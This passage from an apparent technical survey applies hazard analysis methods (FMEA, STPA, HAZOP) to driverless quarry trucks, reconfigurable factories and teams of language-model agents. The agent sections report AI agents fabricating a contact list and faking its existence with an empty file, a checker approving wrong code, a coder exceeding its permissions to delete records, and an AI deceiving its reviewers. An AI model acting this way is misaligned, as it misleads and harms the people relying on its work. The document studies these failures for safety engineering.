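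After a design change, it would probably work better to use the graph to find the affected rows and have a language model redraft only those than to take the cruder approach of having it redraft the whole table. Repeated drafts of the same design can differ, as the voting results from Lynch and colleagues show, so a reviewer could not easily tell which differences in a full redraft came from the change.

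Marking rows and redrafting them would not necessarily reveal a new failure. In the hospital example, the graph could have marked the row for a lost job, but someone would still have had to realise that resending the job might send two robots to the same tray.

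## Quarries and reconfigurable factories: hazards without a failed part

Marking the rows that a design change affects helps only if the danger starts with a failure, because an FMEA lists only failures. Machines that share a workplace can also hurt someone when each of them works as intended. From 2018 to 2020, Mälardalen University, Volvo Construction Equipment and the firm Safety Integrity studied such hazards in the SUCCESS project, using the case of a quarry where driverless trucks work alongside people.

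Up to eight battery-powered trucks, called haulers, carry rock from a mobile crusher to a fixed one. People drive the excavator that feeds the mobile crusher and the wheel loader that fills some of the haulers. A program called Fleet Control gives each hauler its missions and manages traffic. A site operator supervises from a control room, and a second operator can take over a single hauler with a remote control, for example to remove it for repair.

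The SUCCESS Project Team (2020) simulated two haulers on this site and gave one a mission with a single wrong leg. That leg took it onto a fast stretch of road, where it collided with the other hauler coming the opposite way. Both had collision avoidance but not enough time to brake. In another run, a wrong leg made a hauler find its own way along an unplanned route. It finished late but safely, though anyone working on that route would have been at risk.

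An FMEA could include a row for a wrong mission, so this accident still starts with a kind of failure. The handover to the remote control can go wrong without any failure.

### Which commands are unsafe, and when

To analyse the handover, the team used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which builds on Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. Instead of starting from a failed part, engineers ask when a command would be unsafe, whether or not anything has failed. The method has four steps:

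1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The team listed two losses, injury to people and damage to equipment. Its four hazards were a hauler that comes too close to people, enters a dangerous area, squeezes someone, or cannot slow down and stop.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Take each command in turn and ask whether it would be hazardous if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it at the wrong moment, if it came too early, too late or out of order, or if it stopped too soon or lasted too long.
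4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur and how it would lead to a loss.

In a normal handover, the remote operator sends "Request Control" to Fleet Control. If Fleet Control agrees, it sends "Grant Control" to the operator and "Approve Checkout" to the hauler, which then obeys the remote control. To return the hauler, the operator gives control back and Fleet Control sends the hauler "Take Control Back". The team found 15 unsafe commands in this simplified case. The published examples concern two of the messages:

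| Command | Never sent | Sent when it should not be | Sent too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request Control | Not hazardous | The hauler leaves the fleet without the remote operator knowing, and may enter an area where people work or squeeze someone | Not hazardous, only frustrating |
| Approve Checkout | Not hazardous | The hauler switches to remote control with nobody controlling it, which can lead to all four hazards | No entry |

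The causes in step 4 can be ordinary faults, such as a software bug or transmission error that makes Fleet Control send "Approve Checkout" unprompted. STPA therefore finds some of the same faults as FMEA, but it starts from a command instead of a part.

The "not hazardous" rating for losing "Approve Checkout" looks doubtful. If "Grant Control" reaches the operator but "Approve Checkout" never reaches the hauler, the operator believes the hauler is waiting for remote control while it is still on a mission. The loss is harmless only if the operator doesn't act on "Grant Control", and an analyst who considers one command at a time can easily overlook this.

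### An operator who changes their mind

The team then found a hazard that its STPA had missed:

1. An operator who is driving a hauler by remote control hands it back to Fleet Control by mistake.
2. Fleet Control records that it now controls the hauler and orders it to switch to automatic mode.
3. The operator notices the mistake and immediately asks for the hauler again.
4. Fleet Control sends a second order that contradicts the first, which the hauler may not have carried out yet.
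5. Depending on how the hauler handles the two orders, it can end up in the wrong mode.

The operator might then walk up to a hauler that is about to drive off. The danger comes from a short delay during which Fleet Control and the hauler have conflicting information about who is in charge, even though no part has broken and no message has been lost. The operator made a slip, but the system allows an operator to request a hauler twice.

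The team found this problem with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between circles that represent states. They drew a net for each system, joined the nets, and ran the combined net with different communication delays. In one run, the net got stuck with tokens in both of the hauler's modes at once. A real hauler can't be in both modes, but this result led the team to the conflicting orders. They recommended looking for such cases early, while designers can still add confirmations for critical messages and safe states for the machines.

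This method has weaknesses. The net covered one hauler with two modes, and a net for the whole fleet would be far larger. The team also found it hard to argue that a net was correct, because they had to adjust the separate nets while joining them until the normal handover worked, and these adjustments could introduce errors.

### The same handover in an FMEA

In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat used a mixture of FMEA and a guideword study to compare two designs for the handover. In the first, the remote control requests a hauler from Fleet Control, and the three systems exchange five messages. In the second, the remote control sends its request directly to the hauler, which then requests its release from Fleet Control. This takes four messages.

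A program turned diagrams of these messages into an empty table, and experts filled it in. Each machine or control system got ordinary FMEA rows, with severity scored from 1 to 10. Each message got rows for the guidewords "other than", "loss" and "late". The researchers also added a column for the failure's location on the site. If the remote control connects to the wrong hauler, the severity is 9 where people service the machines. The severity is 6 if that hauler is standing at a charger, where it may drive off, damage the charger and stop production.

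The two analyses overlap, but each has gaps:

| Danger | FMEA with guidewords | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A hauler leaves the fleet although nobody asked | Listed: in the second design, a faulty hauler can request its own release | Listed: Fleet Control sends "Approve Checkout" unprompted |
| The wrong hauler obeys the remote control | Listed, both as a component failure and as a wrong hauler number in a message | Not in the published examples, though the question about sending a command wrongly could reveal it |
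| A hauler has left the fleet but has not yet connected to the remote control | The researchers noticed it in the message diagrams | Partly listed, as a hauler that moves with nobody in control |
| The operator hands a hauler back and at once asks for it again | Not listed | Not listed |

The third danger is worse than it looks, because a hauler that is between the fleet and the remote operator's control may not respond to either operator's emergency button. The remote operator's button stops only the connected hauler, and the control room's button stops only haulers in the fleet. This also casts doubt on the STPA rating of a late "Request Control" as merely frustrating, because the remote operator can't stop the hauler until the request goes through.

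An ordinary FMEA has no failure mode to record for the fourth danger. The guideword "late" might prompt an analyst to think of it, but only if they also know which mode the hauler is in when the message arrives. Neither table contains that information. Baumgart and colleagues acknowledged that their diagrams leave out the machines' states, and that failures that spread across several systems are hard to find this way.

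The comparison does not show which method finds more hazards, because some of the same researchers applied both methods, the two studies analysed slightly different versions of the handover, and nobody counted the hazards that only one method found. For this handover, the most useful addition to either table was a model of what each machine believes about the others.

### Guidewords and fault trees for the whole site

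For a wider analysis, the project combined guidewords with fault trees. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, analysts apply guidewords to features of the system, much as in the satellite tables. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, applied nine groups of guidewords to eight systems in the quarry. Some of the results for communication were as follows:

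| Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequences | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The position of the wheel loader or crusher arrives late | A hauler gets too close to another machine | Roadside short-range radios |
| More | Fleet software receives the same message twice | A hauler gets too close to a person or machine | Give some messages priority over others |
| Part of | A hauler receives only part of its mission | It fails to finish or enters an area where people work | More wireless access points, and resending the message |
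| Incorrect | A hauler receives the wrong mission or route | It enters an area where people work and injures someone | An efficient network protocol |

Some of these remedies do not fit the failures they are meant to address. One listed cause of a wrong mission is a person giving the wrong command, which a better network would only deliver more reliably. Resending an incomplete message can also produce the duplicate listed in the second row, like the resent job in the hospital.

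Ul Muram and colleagues next used the hazards from these tables to build fault trees for human injury, machine damage and mission failure. In the injury tree, a hauler may enter a restricted area because of a communication failure, bad weather or a failure to detect an obstacle. They traced each of these to causes such as a dirty camera lens, a lost network connection or a wrong command. They considered communication failure the most vulnerable event but gave no probabilities to support the ranking.

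The trees show how a deviation leads to an accident, which the tables show only row by row. But the trees are derived from the tables, so they are not an independent check. The researchers concluded that every accident in the trees comes from a communication failure or a failed component, but this leaves out cases where an operator changes their mind.

### What STPA did not find

The SUCCESS Project Team sorted the quarry's hazards using a classification by Patrick Redmond and assessed how well STPA could find each kind:

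| Kind of hazard | Can STPA find it? |
|---|---|
| Interface: one system passes a failure or bad command to another | Yes |
| Interoperability: sender and receiver understand a message differently | Yes, with an extra guideword |
| Reconfiguration: a change of route, task or machines creates a danger | To a limited extent |
| Resource: machines compete for something they share, such as the radio network | Not directly |
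| Proximity: machines or people get in each other's way | Not directly |

Proximity is the main danger in a quarry, so this is a serious gap. The team listed "too close to people" as a hazard in step 1, but that came from its knowledge of the site. The control diagram shows who commands whom but not distances or roads, so it can't reveal that two routes now cross.

The project used rules about where machines can be to control these hazards. At a loading point, for example, the server admits one hauler at a time and makes the others wait. Geofences (virtual boundaries) keep haulers out of areas where people work, and the server can put a wider boundary around a hauler whose obstacle sensor has failed. These rules work regardless of why the machines came close to each other, but they depend on accurate position data and correctly placed boundaries.

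The boundaries may not stay accurate for long. The rock piles move as the loader empties them, and its driver can set new loading points. Managers can add haulers, change routes or switch from loading under the crusher to loading with the wheel loader. After such a change, the team would have to revisit the control diagram and repeat the search for unsafe commands. The team expected this to take a huge effort, yet the site may need to change from one day to the next.

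Some findings from the original analysis would still hold. A wrong mission can still cause a collision, and a hauler without a controller is still dangerous. But the site operator can't use the analysis to determine which machines will meet on today's routes, whether the radio network can carry the extra traffic, or whether a newly arrived machine interprets a command the same way as the old ones. These questions depend on facts that did not exist when the engineers did the analysis, so they have to be checked later.

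### Factory agents that book dangerous work

In *Safe and reconfigurable manufacturing*, Massouh, Danielsson and colleagues (2024) gave part of this task to the agents that plan production. Their design is for Plug and Produce factories, where a new machine can join a line without anyone reprogramming the rest. Every machine, robot and human operator has a resource agent that lists its skills, such as loading or drilling. Every workpiece has a part agent that looks for the skills needed to make it.

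Engineers attach hazards to each skill. For each hazard, they record a risk level, high or low, and the type of skill it endangers. Each skill also has an operating space, the area that the machine or person occupies while using the skill. A robot that swings its arm correctly can therefore be a hazard to an operator in the same space, even though nothing has failed.

Part agents plan one at a time, as follows:

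1. The agent takes the next goal for its workpiece.
2. It finds every plan that the available resources could carry out.
3. It chooses the cheapest plan.
4. For each skill in the plan, it looks up the hazards, including those of any other skills that this one relies on. If a risk is high, it looks for skills of the endangered type whose operating space overlaps.
5. It books the skill it needs and also the endangered skills, so that no other agent can use them at the same time.

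For example, a gripper's loading skill needs a robot to move the gripper, and this movement poses a high risk to an operator who is loading in the same space. The part agent therefore books both the robot and the operator's loading skill, which it will not use. This prevents anyone from booking the operator to load another workpiece while the robot is moving, but leaves the operator free for other tasks.

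The agents choose a plan by cost before they consider its risk. Unless the cost included lost time, they would pick a plan that blocks the operator for an hour over a slightly higher-cost plan that endangers nobody. Massouh and colleagues left two problems to future work: finding the lowest-cost schedule for the whole factory and replanning after a machine fails.

They tested the strategy on a model of two workpieces, each of which an operator prepares, a robot loads and a machine processes. Each workpiece can be at one of five stages, and the operator, robot and machine can each be available or booked. This gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 combinations. They used NuSMV, a model checker, to explore which of these the agents' schedules could reach.

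| | Hazardous machine | Safer replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 16 | 20 |
| Can the operator prepare one workpiece while the robot loads the other? | No | No |
| Can the operator prepare one workpiece while the machine processes the other? | No | Yes |

After the swap, the agents allowed more work in parallel without anyone rewriting the safety rules. The extra states arose because the agents dropped a restriction that was unnecessary with the new machine. They do not mean that the factory is safer.

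The formal proof is weaker than it appears. As printed, the safety requirement forbids only states in which the first workpiece endangers the operator preparing the second *and* the second endangers the operator preparing the first. Each workpiece would have to be at two stages at once, which is impossible, so even a dangerous schedule would satisfy the requirement. The condition should have used "or". The list of reachable states is better evidence because it contains none of the unsafe combinations.

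The test also left out the design's main benefit, because each resource in the model had only one skill, so booking the operator's skill booked the operator completely. The agents can account only for hazards that engineers have attached to a skill. A person who walks into the robot's space unexpectedly is not part of any plan, so the design keeps the factory's separate safety controller, which stops the machines when sensors detect someone.

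### Certificates with conditions

The Plug and Produce agents share one control system, but machines from different makers may meet for the first time in a field or on a road. In *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, Trapp (2015) pointed out that joining safe systems does not necessarily create a safe whole. Trapp proposed a conditional safety certificate, which a machine carries and evaluates when it connects to others. Safety experts write and approve the certificate in advance but leave some conditions open.

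The main example is a tractor that lets the implement behind it, such as a baler, control its acceleration. The certificate has three elements:

| Element | Meaning | Tractor example |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | What the machine promises its partners, and how much confidence they can have in it | The tractor will accelerate safely on the implement's commands |
| Demand | What a partner must promise in return | Each command will be within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value |
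| Run-time evidence | What the machines must check while they are together | The driver is alert, and both machines follow the industry's ISOBUS standard |

The demands can come from an FMEA. Engineers list how a service such as "acceleration command" could fail: a wrong value, a missing or unwanted command, or one that comes too early or too late. They do not know what the next part will be, so they turn each failure into a demand that any connected part must rule it out, instead of tracing its effects.

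Run-time evidence covers facts that no machine can guarantee alone. For example, if a tractor relies on two devices as backups for each other, the machines must connect before they can check whether both devices depend on the same third device.

A certificate can offer several levels of guarantee, each with a logical formula for its conditions. Suppose D means that the implement meets the demand on its commands, S that both machines follow the standard, and A that the driver is alert:

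- Full automatic acceleration: D AND S AND A
- Gentle automatic acceleration: D AND S
- Manual driving only: no conditions

If the driver stops paying attention, A becomes false and the first guarantee lapses, but the second still holds, so the tractor can continue with gentler acceleration. If the implement can no longer keep its commands accurate, D becomes false and only manual driving remains. Any other machine that relied on a lapsed guarantee must re-evaluate its own certificate and may lose a guarantee too.

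The certificate shows which promises still hold, but engineers have to design a safe way to move from one level to the next, because a tractor with a heavy load cannot change as quickly as a formula. In this example, returning to manual driving because the driver is distracted would be a poor choice, so the middle level is useful.

The method also requires machines to use the same names for services and failures, because otherwise they can't compare a demand with a guarantee. This is more realistic in farming, which has the ISOBUS standard, than in an industry without one. The experts must also assess every level in advance, so a certificate covers only situations they anticipated. Trapp considered letting machines do their own hazard analysis when they meet something new, but thought regulators were very unlikely to accept it and found no significant research on how to do it.

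In the quarry, a certificate could require Fleet Control and a hauler to agree on who is in control before the hauler moves. The hauler would then remain stopped after the operator changed their mind, instead of driving off in the wrong mode. But an engineer would have to include that condition, and neither the FMEA nor the STPA of the handover had revealed the need for it.

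## Teams of language-model agents: listing and ranking their failure modes

The quarry's machines exchanged a small set of fixed commands, so engineers could ask what would happen if each command came late or not at all. Language-model agents mostly send one another ordinary sentences, which the receiving agent can misinterpret even when they arrive on time and intact.

A language-model agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act, for example by searching a database or running code. It plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe three ways for several such agents to divide work within one organisation:

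- Under an orchestrator, one agent splits up the task, gives the pieces to specialists and combines their results.
- In a swarm, the agents discuss a shared problem with no agent in charge.
- In a task force, each agent permanently runs its own area, such as stock or pricing, and deals with the others when their work overlaps.

A team's layout affects how errors spread. If an orchestrator splits a task badly, the specialist agents are unlikely to detect the mistake, because they generally receive only their own parts of the task.

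### Six ways a team can fail

Reid and colleagues list six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Failure mode | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an error and the others accept it as fact | A forecasting agent reads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K". Other agents buy materials, book overtime and reserve trucks for ten times the real demand |
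| Communication failure | Two agents understand the same words differently, or one fills a gap with a guess | A grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but fragile. A publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents that use the same model share its blind spots | Five fraud detectors miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the payments look safe |
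| Conformity bias | Agents adopt a view because other agents have stated it | A marketing panel follows its first speaker's preference for social media and drops channels that would suit the product better |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to account for what another knows or will do | One agent orders large stocks of a fashionable games console while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell |
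| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own target at the expense of the whole | One agent must keep shelves full and another must save cash. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 |

An FMEA would list only some of these six as failure modes. The misread chart is a failure mode, and the cascade is its system effect. Monoculture is a common cause of several failures. In the last two examples no agent has broken down, so an analyst looking for a failed part would miss them, just as they would miss the case of the quarry operator who changed their mind. The list is therefore most useful as a set of prompts for the analyst to apply to every pair of agents that exchange messages or share resources.

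### Estimating how likely each failure is

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real harm than the last: simulation, testing in a realistic but isolated setting, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full use with monitoring. They rely most on simulation before deployment because an agent's behaviour depends on earlier events, so a single question can't show how a team behaves after several rounds.

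The tests vary with the failure mode:

- For a cascade, testers plant the misread forecast and add up the cost of everything the other agents do as a result.
- For communication, they search the logs for ambiguous words such as "stable" and count how often the receiving agent asks for clarification.
- For monoculture, they give every agent the same unfamiliar fraud cases and measure how similar the answers are.
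- For conformity, they have one agent argue strongly for a particular plan and check whether the others evaluate it or merely elaborate on it.
- For theory of mind, they ask each agent to predict another's next action and compare the prediction with what happens.

Reid and colleagues have doubts about all such tests, which they organise under five kinds of validity:

| Kind of validity | Question | How a test can fall short |
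|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | A simulation leaves out time pressure or missing information |
| Criterion | Do the results predict real outcomes? | Success on basic coding tasks does not carry over to harder ones |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended quality? | Two agents express the same idea in different words, so a similarity score makes them look diverse |
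| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | An agent that is greedy in a simple game behaves differently in a real negotiation |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | A company deploys a team because of a test that missed its worst failure |

Close human oversight during a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. An agent's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its action. Testers often use another language model to read the logs, and they have to recheck its judgements against human ones whenever the agent team's tasks, layout or models change.

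To allow for these weaknesses, Reid and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate in real use by multiplying the rate in simulation, p, by a safety factor, n, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. This is sensibly cautious but crude. If a failure never occurs in simulation, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, and a rate of 0.3 with a factor of 4 gives 1.2, which isn't a probability. The choice of n is also a matter of judgement.

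They deliberately left out severity because it depends on what an organisation uses the agents for. Their method therefore produces a list of failures and some evidence about occurrence, but no ranking.

### From risk factors to consequences

The same institute published a follow-up in August 2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, trace each failure through four steps. One of their examples concerns a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney:

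| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | A condition that makes failure more likely | The chatbot sends requests to a booking agent in free text |
| Mechanism | How the condition leads to the failure | The request omits the departure airport and class of travel, and the booking agent assumes the usual ones |
| Failure mode | The specific way the team fails | The booking agent acts on a different trip from the one the contractor wants |
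| Consequence | The resulting harm | The company buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city |

Prevention controls act before the failure. Here, the chatbot could fill in a form with a field for the airport, and the booking agent would stop and ask if the field were empty. Recovery controls detect an ongoing failure and limit the harm, for example by allowing time to cancel the booking. The framework also includes activities that test whether the controls work, and foundations that other controls need, such as logs and agent identities. In an FMEA, prevention would mostly lower the occurrence score, while recovery would improve detection or reduce severity.

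The framework's other main question is who can apply each control, which depends on who governs the agents:

- If one organisation governs them all, it can apply every control itself.
- If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. Two companies may give a field called "deadline" different meanings, and neither can settle the matter alone.
- On the open internet, no central authority exists. An organisation can restrict and check its own agents, but other controls depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure.

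An FMEA remedy column would therefore need to name who can carry out each remedy. A company can also wrongly assume that it governs every agent in the team. If a customer uses a personal agent to deal with the company's service agent, the team includes an agent that the company does not govern.

One of the cases is real and comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies shared a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. An analyst might have rated "creates an empty file" as harmless, because its local effect is trivial.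 The agents used different models, but this alone did not stop the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence.

They offer controls for organisations to choose from, but do not estimate how much each one reduces the risk. They also found that few companies had deliberately connected agents into teams by mid-2026, with coding tools the main exception, so there is little operating experience to base such estimates on.

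### What recorded runs show

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted failures in traces of agent teams, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. They developed a failure classification called MAST from 150 traces. To test whether the categories could be applied consistently, annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven popular agent systems, and a language model labelled most of them.

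MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts against its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
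| | Drifts off the task | 7.4% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checks the work incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks the work partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ends the task too early | 6.2% |

Many of the checks were superficial. In ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, the checks passed a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal of the task, ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25% to about 41%, but the team still failed most of them.

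The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which are now several generations old. Current models may well be less likely to lose track of a conversation or repeat a step, so the percentages are a poor guide to teams built today.

Newer figures exist for one important failure mode. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations, using three more recent models, and compared failed runs with successful ones:

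| Model | Failed runs with an incorrect check | Successful runs with an incorrect check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This failure mode best separated failed runs from successful ones for all three models, so weak checking persisted in the newer models. The link does not prove that bad checks caused the failures, because a run that ends with a wrong answer will often contain a check that wrongly accepted it. The paper also lists overall rates for MAST's failure modes, but they match the figures Cemri and colleagues had already published, so they aren't a second measurement.

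MAST does not cover every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own private information, some of MAST's failure modes, such as restarting a shared conversation, no longer arise. New ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures in forecasting teams to MAST. In one, later agents turned thin evidence into a confident probability without checking it, which fits MAST's verification group. In another, the agents' estimates settled near the midpoint, which had no clean match in MAST.

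A larger gap concerns severity. MAST mostly lists ways to fail at a task, but some of the worst outcomes come from agents that exceed their authority while working on it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes such actions in a broader table of failures and traces them to causes such as excessive permissions and ambiguous instructions.

### An FMEA for a planner, a coder and a checker

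Suppose an online shop asks a team of three agents for a refund feature: "Customers can return goods within 30 days and get back what they paid." The planner turns this into a list of instructions, the coder writes the program and the checker approves or rejects it. Approved code goes live automatically.

The following table has five rows, with invented scores for severity (S) and occurrence (O).

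| Row | Function | Failure mode and cause | Local effect | System effect | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner lists the requirements | Omits "what they paid" while shortening the request | The plan refunds the list price | The shop refunds more than customers paid | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | Planner instructs the coder | Gives an ambiguous instruction, because "30 days" has no starting point | The coder assumes the order date | The shop refuses valid returns of late deliveries | 4 | 5 |
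| 3 | Coder writes the payment step | Writes incorrect logic that does not look for an earlier refund | A second click sends a second payment | Customers can claim twice | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Coder updates the database | Exceeds its task because it has too many permissions | It deletes old orders | The shop loses its sales records | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Checker compares the program with the request | Approves wrong work after confirming only that the code runs | The program is marked "approved" | Any fault in rows 1 to 4 goes live | 9 | 5 |

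The planner deserves at least two rows. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a similar team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

### When the checker approves wrong work

The checker is the only safeguard between the coder and the live shop, so the detection scores in rows 1 to 4 all depend on it. Suppose the score is the number of faults in ten that would get past the checker, rounded up. A sound checker misses 40% of the faults in row 1, 20% in rows 2 and 3, and 10% in row 4. The rate is highest in row 1 because an omission is hard to see.

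A weak checker approves some of the work without an effective check. If w is the share that it approves in this way, and m is the sound checker's miss rate, then

weak checker's miss rate = w + (1 − w) × m

With w = 0.5, the miss rate for row 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the detection score rises from 1 to 6. The table lists each row's detection score and then its RPN.

| Row | No checker | Sound checker | Weak checker |
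|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omitted requirement | 10 (240) | 4 (96) | 7 (168) |
| 2. Ambiguous instruction | 10 (200) | 2 (40) | 6 (120) |
| 3. Double refund | 10 (320) | 2 (64) | 6 (192) |
| 4. Deleted records | 10 (180) | 1 (18) | 6 (108) |

All four RPNs rise, and they rise by the largest factor for the faults that a sound checker catches most easily. The RPN for deleted records rises sixfold. The double refund now ranks above the omitted requirement. As w approaches 1, every detection score approaches 10, as if the team had no checker.

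PTCOG (2026), an association for particle therapy, scored the same radiotherapy failures first without a quality check and then with each of several kinds of check. A software team could rescore its own failures this way whenever it replaces its checker or changes the checker's instructions.

Row 5 is harder to score. A checker that approves work without looking at it does no harm if the work is correct, so under the usual rule that a part's inputs are correct, the row might drop out of the table. The analyst has to treat the checker like backup equipment and assume that one of the earlier faults has already occurred. Nothing comes after the checker, so its detection score is 10 and its RPN is 9 × 5 × 10 = 450. This is the highest RPN in the table, but it counts the same harm as rows 1 to 4, so the RPNs should not be added together. It does show that a better checker would improve all four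 of those rows.

If the checker compares the program with the plan instead of the customer's request, even a perfect checker can't find the omitted requirement, and the detection score for row 1 goes back to 10. A second language model might also share the coder's blind spots, a problem discussed in the next section. The best remedy for the deleted records is to limit what the agents can do. Pan and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and putting a separate gate, which the agents can't alter, in front of risky actions. If the coder has no permission to delete orders, the shop's records are safe however poor the checker is.

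The shop can measure the checker's miss rate directly by planting known errors in the drafts it checks and counting how many it catches. Reid and colleagues suggest this test for human reviewers, and it would also work for a checking agent. The figures from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* could not replace the test because they describe how runs ended, so they leave out wrong drafts that a check caught and the agents then corrected.

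### Why occurrence scores are hard to justify

To estimate how often the coder will delete records on its own, the shop could run the team many times and count the deletions. Planting errors wouldn't measure this rate. The count would take many jobs, because the same team can behave differently each time it gets the same task. If the team deletes records in one job out of 500, it still has an 82% chance of getting through 100 test jobs without doing so. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500, the shop would need about 1,500 test jobs without a deletion.

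Those results may not stay valid for long, because a team of agents may change several times before anyone finishes 1,500 tests. A pump's failure rate, by comparison, can stay useful for years. Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update, and note that rewording its instructions can effectively make it a different agent. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired when the model, the tools or the documents the agents consult have changed.

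Published frequencies don't solve the problem, because they come from other teams and other tasks. MAST's percentages are also shares of failures, not rates per job. Repeated steps make up 15.7% of the failures in MAST. Over 100 jobs, that share would mean about 1.6 cases of repetition for a team with 10 recorded failures and about 12.6 for a team with 80. Pan and colleagues point out that converting a count of failures into a rate requires a record of exposure, such as the number of jobs, hours or tool calls.

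Failures can also come in clusters, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues examined how often Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. The rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Allowing for the uneven spread of events raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. A bad model update could cause a similar burst of failures in a team of agents.

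The ranking can depend on these uncertain scores. In the example, deleted records have the lowest RPN in every column. If their occurrence score were 4 instead of 2, their RPN with the weak checker would be 9 × 4 × 6 = 216, the highest of the four. Few teams have enough evidence to justify a score of 2 over a 4. It would be safer to act on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 whatever its RPN, as carmakers once did, and to use occurrence scores only to order the rest.

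### How close published work comes to a full FMEA

Recent work on language-model agents mostly borrows parts of FMEA instead of carrying out the whole analysis on one particular team.

The "AI-FMEA" by Pan and colleagues lists 12 failure modes, including information lost between agents, with typical causes, warning signs and controls. However, it covers AI systems in general, has no column for effects and gives no scores. A team could still use it to fill in the first columns of its own table. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) could serve a similar purpose, because it sorts failures by source, type, stage of work and the agent's capabilities.

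Where severity ratings appear, they rest on judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by the scope of the harm, whether it can be reversed, how independently the agent was acting and how easily someone could detect the problem beforehand. It describes its ratings as illustrative and not validated. These criteria also mix severity with detection, which an FMEA keeps separate so that a better check doesn't make a deadly failure look mild. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) fills in a single FMEA row, for an AI system that learns to deceive its human reviewers. It rates severity as "catastrophic", occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as "extremely low". The row is a clear illustration, but its occurrence rating could mean one in ten or one in a million.

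The blog post *Integrating the 14 Failure Modes of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes ranking MAST's failure modes by RPN. This is difficult because a failure mode from a general list has no fixed severity. An agent that repeats a web search wastes a little money, but one that repeats a refund may pay a customer twice.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) applied FMEA ideas to a working system, but only to sort problems that monitors had already found. The system searched company documents for unrecorded debts. The researchers ran it 220 times on 120 made-up bundles of documents, some with planted errors. They assessed each finding by severity, probability and exposure (how widely and for how long it would affect the system), because they thought the usual severity, occurrence and detection don't fully capture an AI system's operational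 and organisational context. Fixed rules then sent 243 serious findings to people and 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking.

This left people far fewer findings to read, but the monitors couldn't distinguish bundles with planted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues concluded that faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid errors in individual tasks. People who read only the 243 serious findings could therefore learn where the system was badly assembled, but not which of its results were wrong.

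## Language-model agents that diagnose their own team's failures

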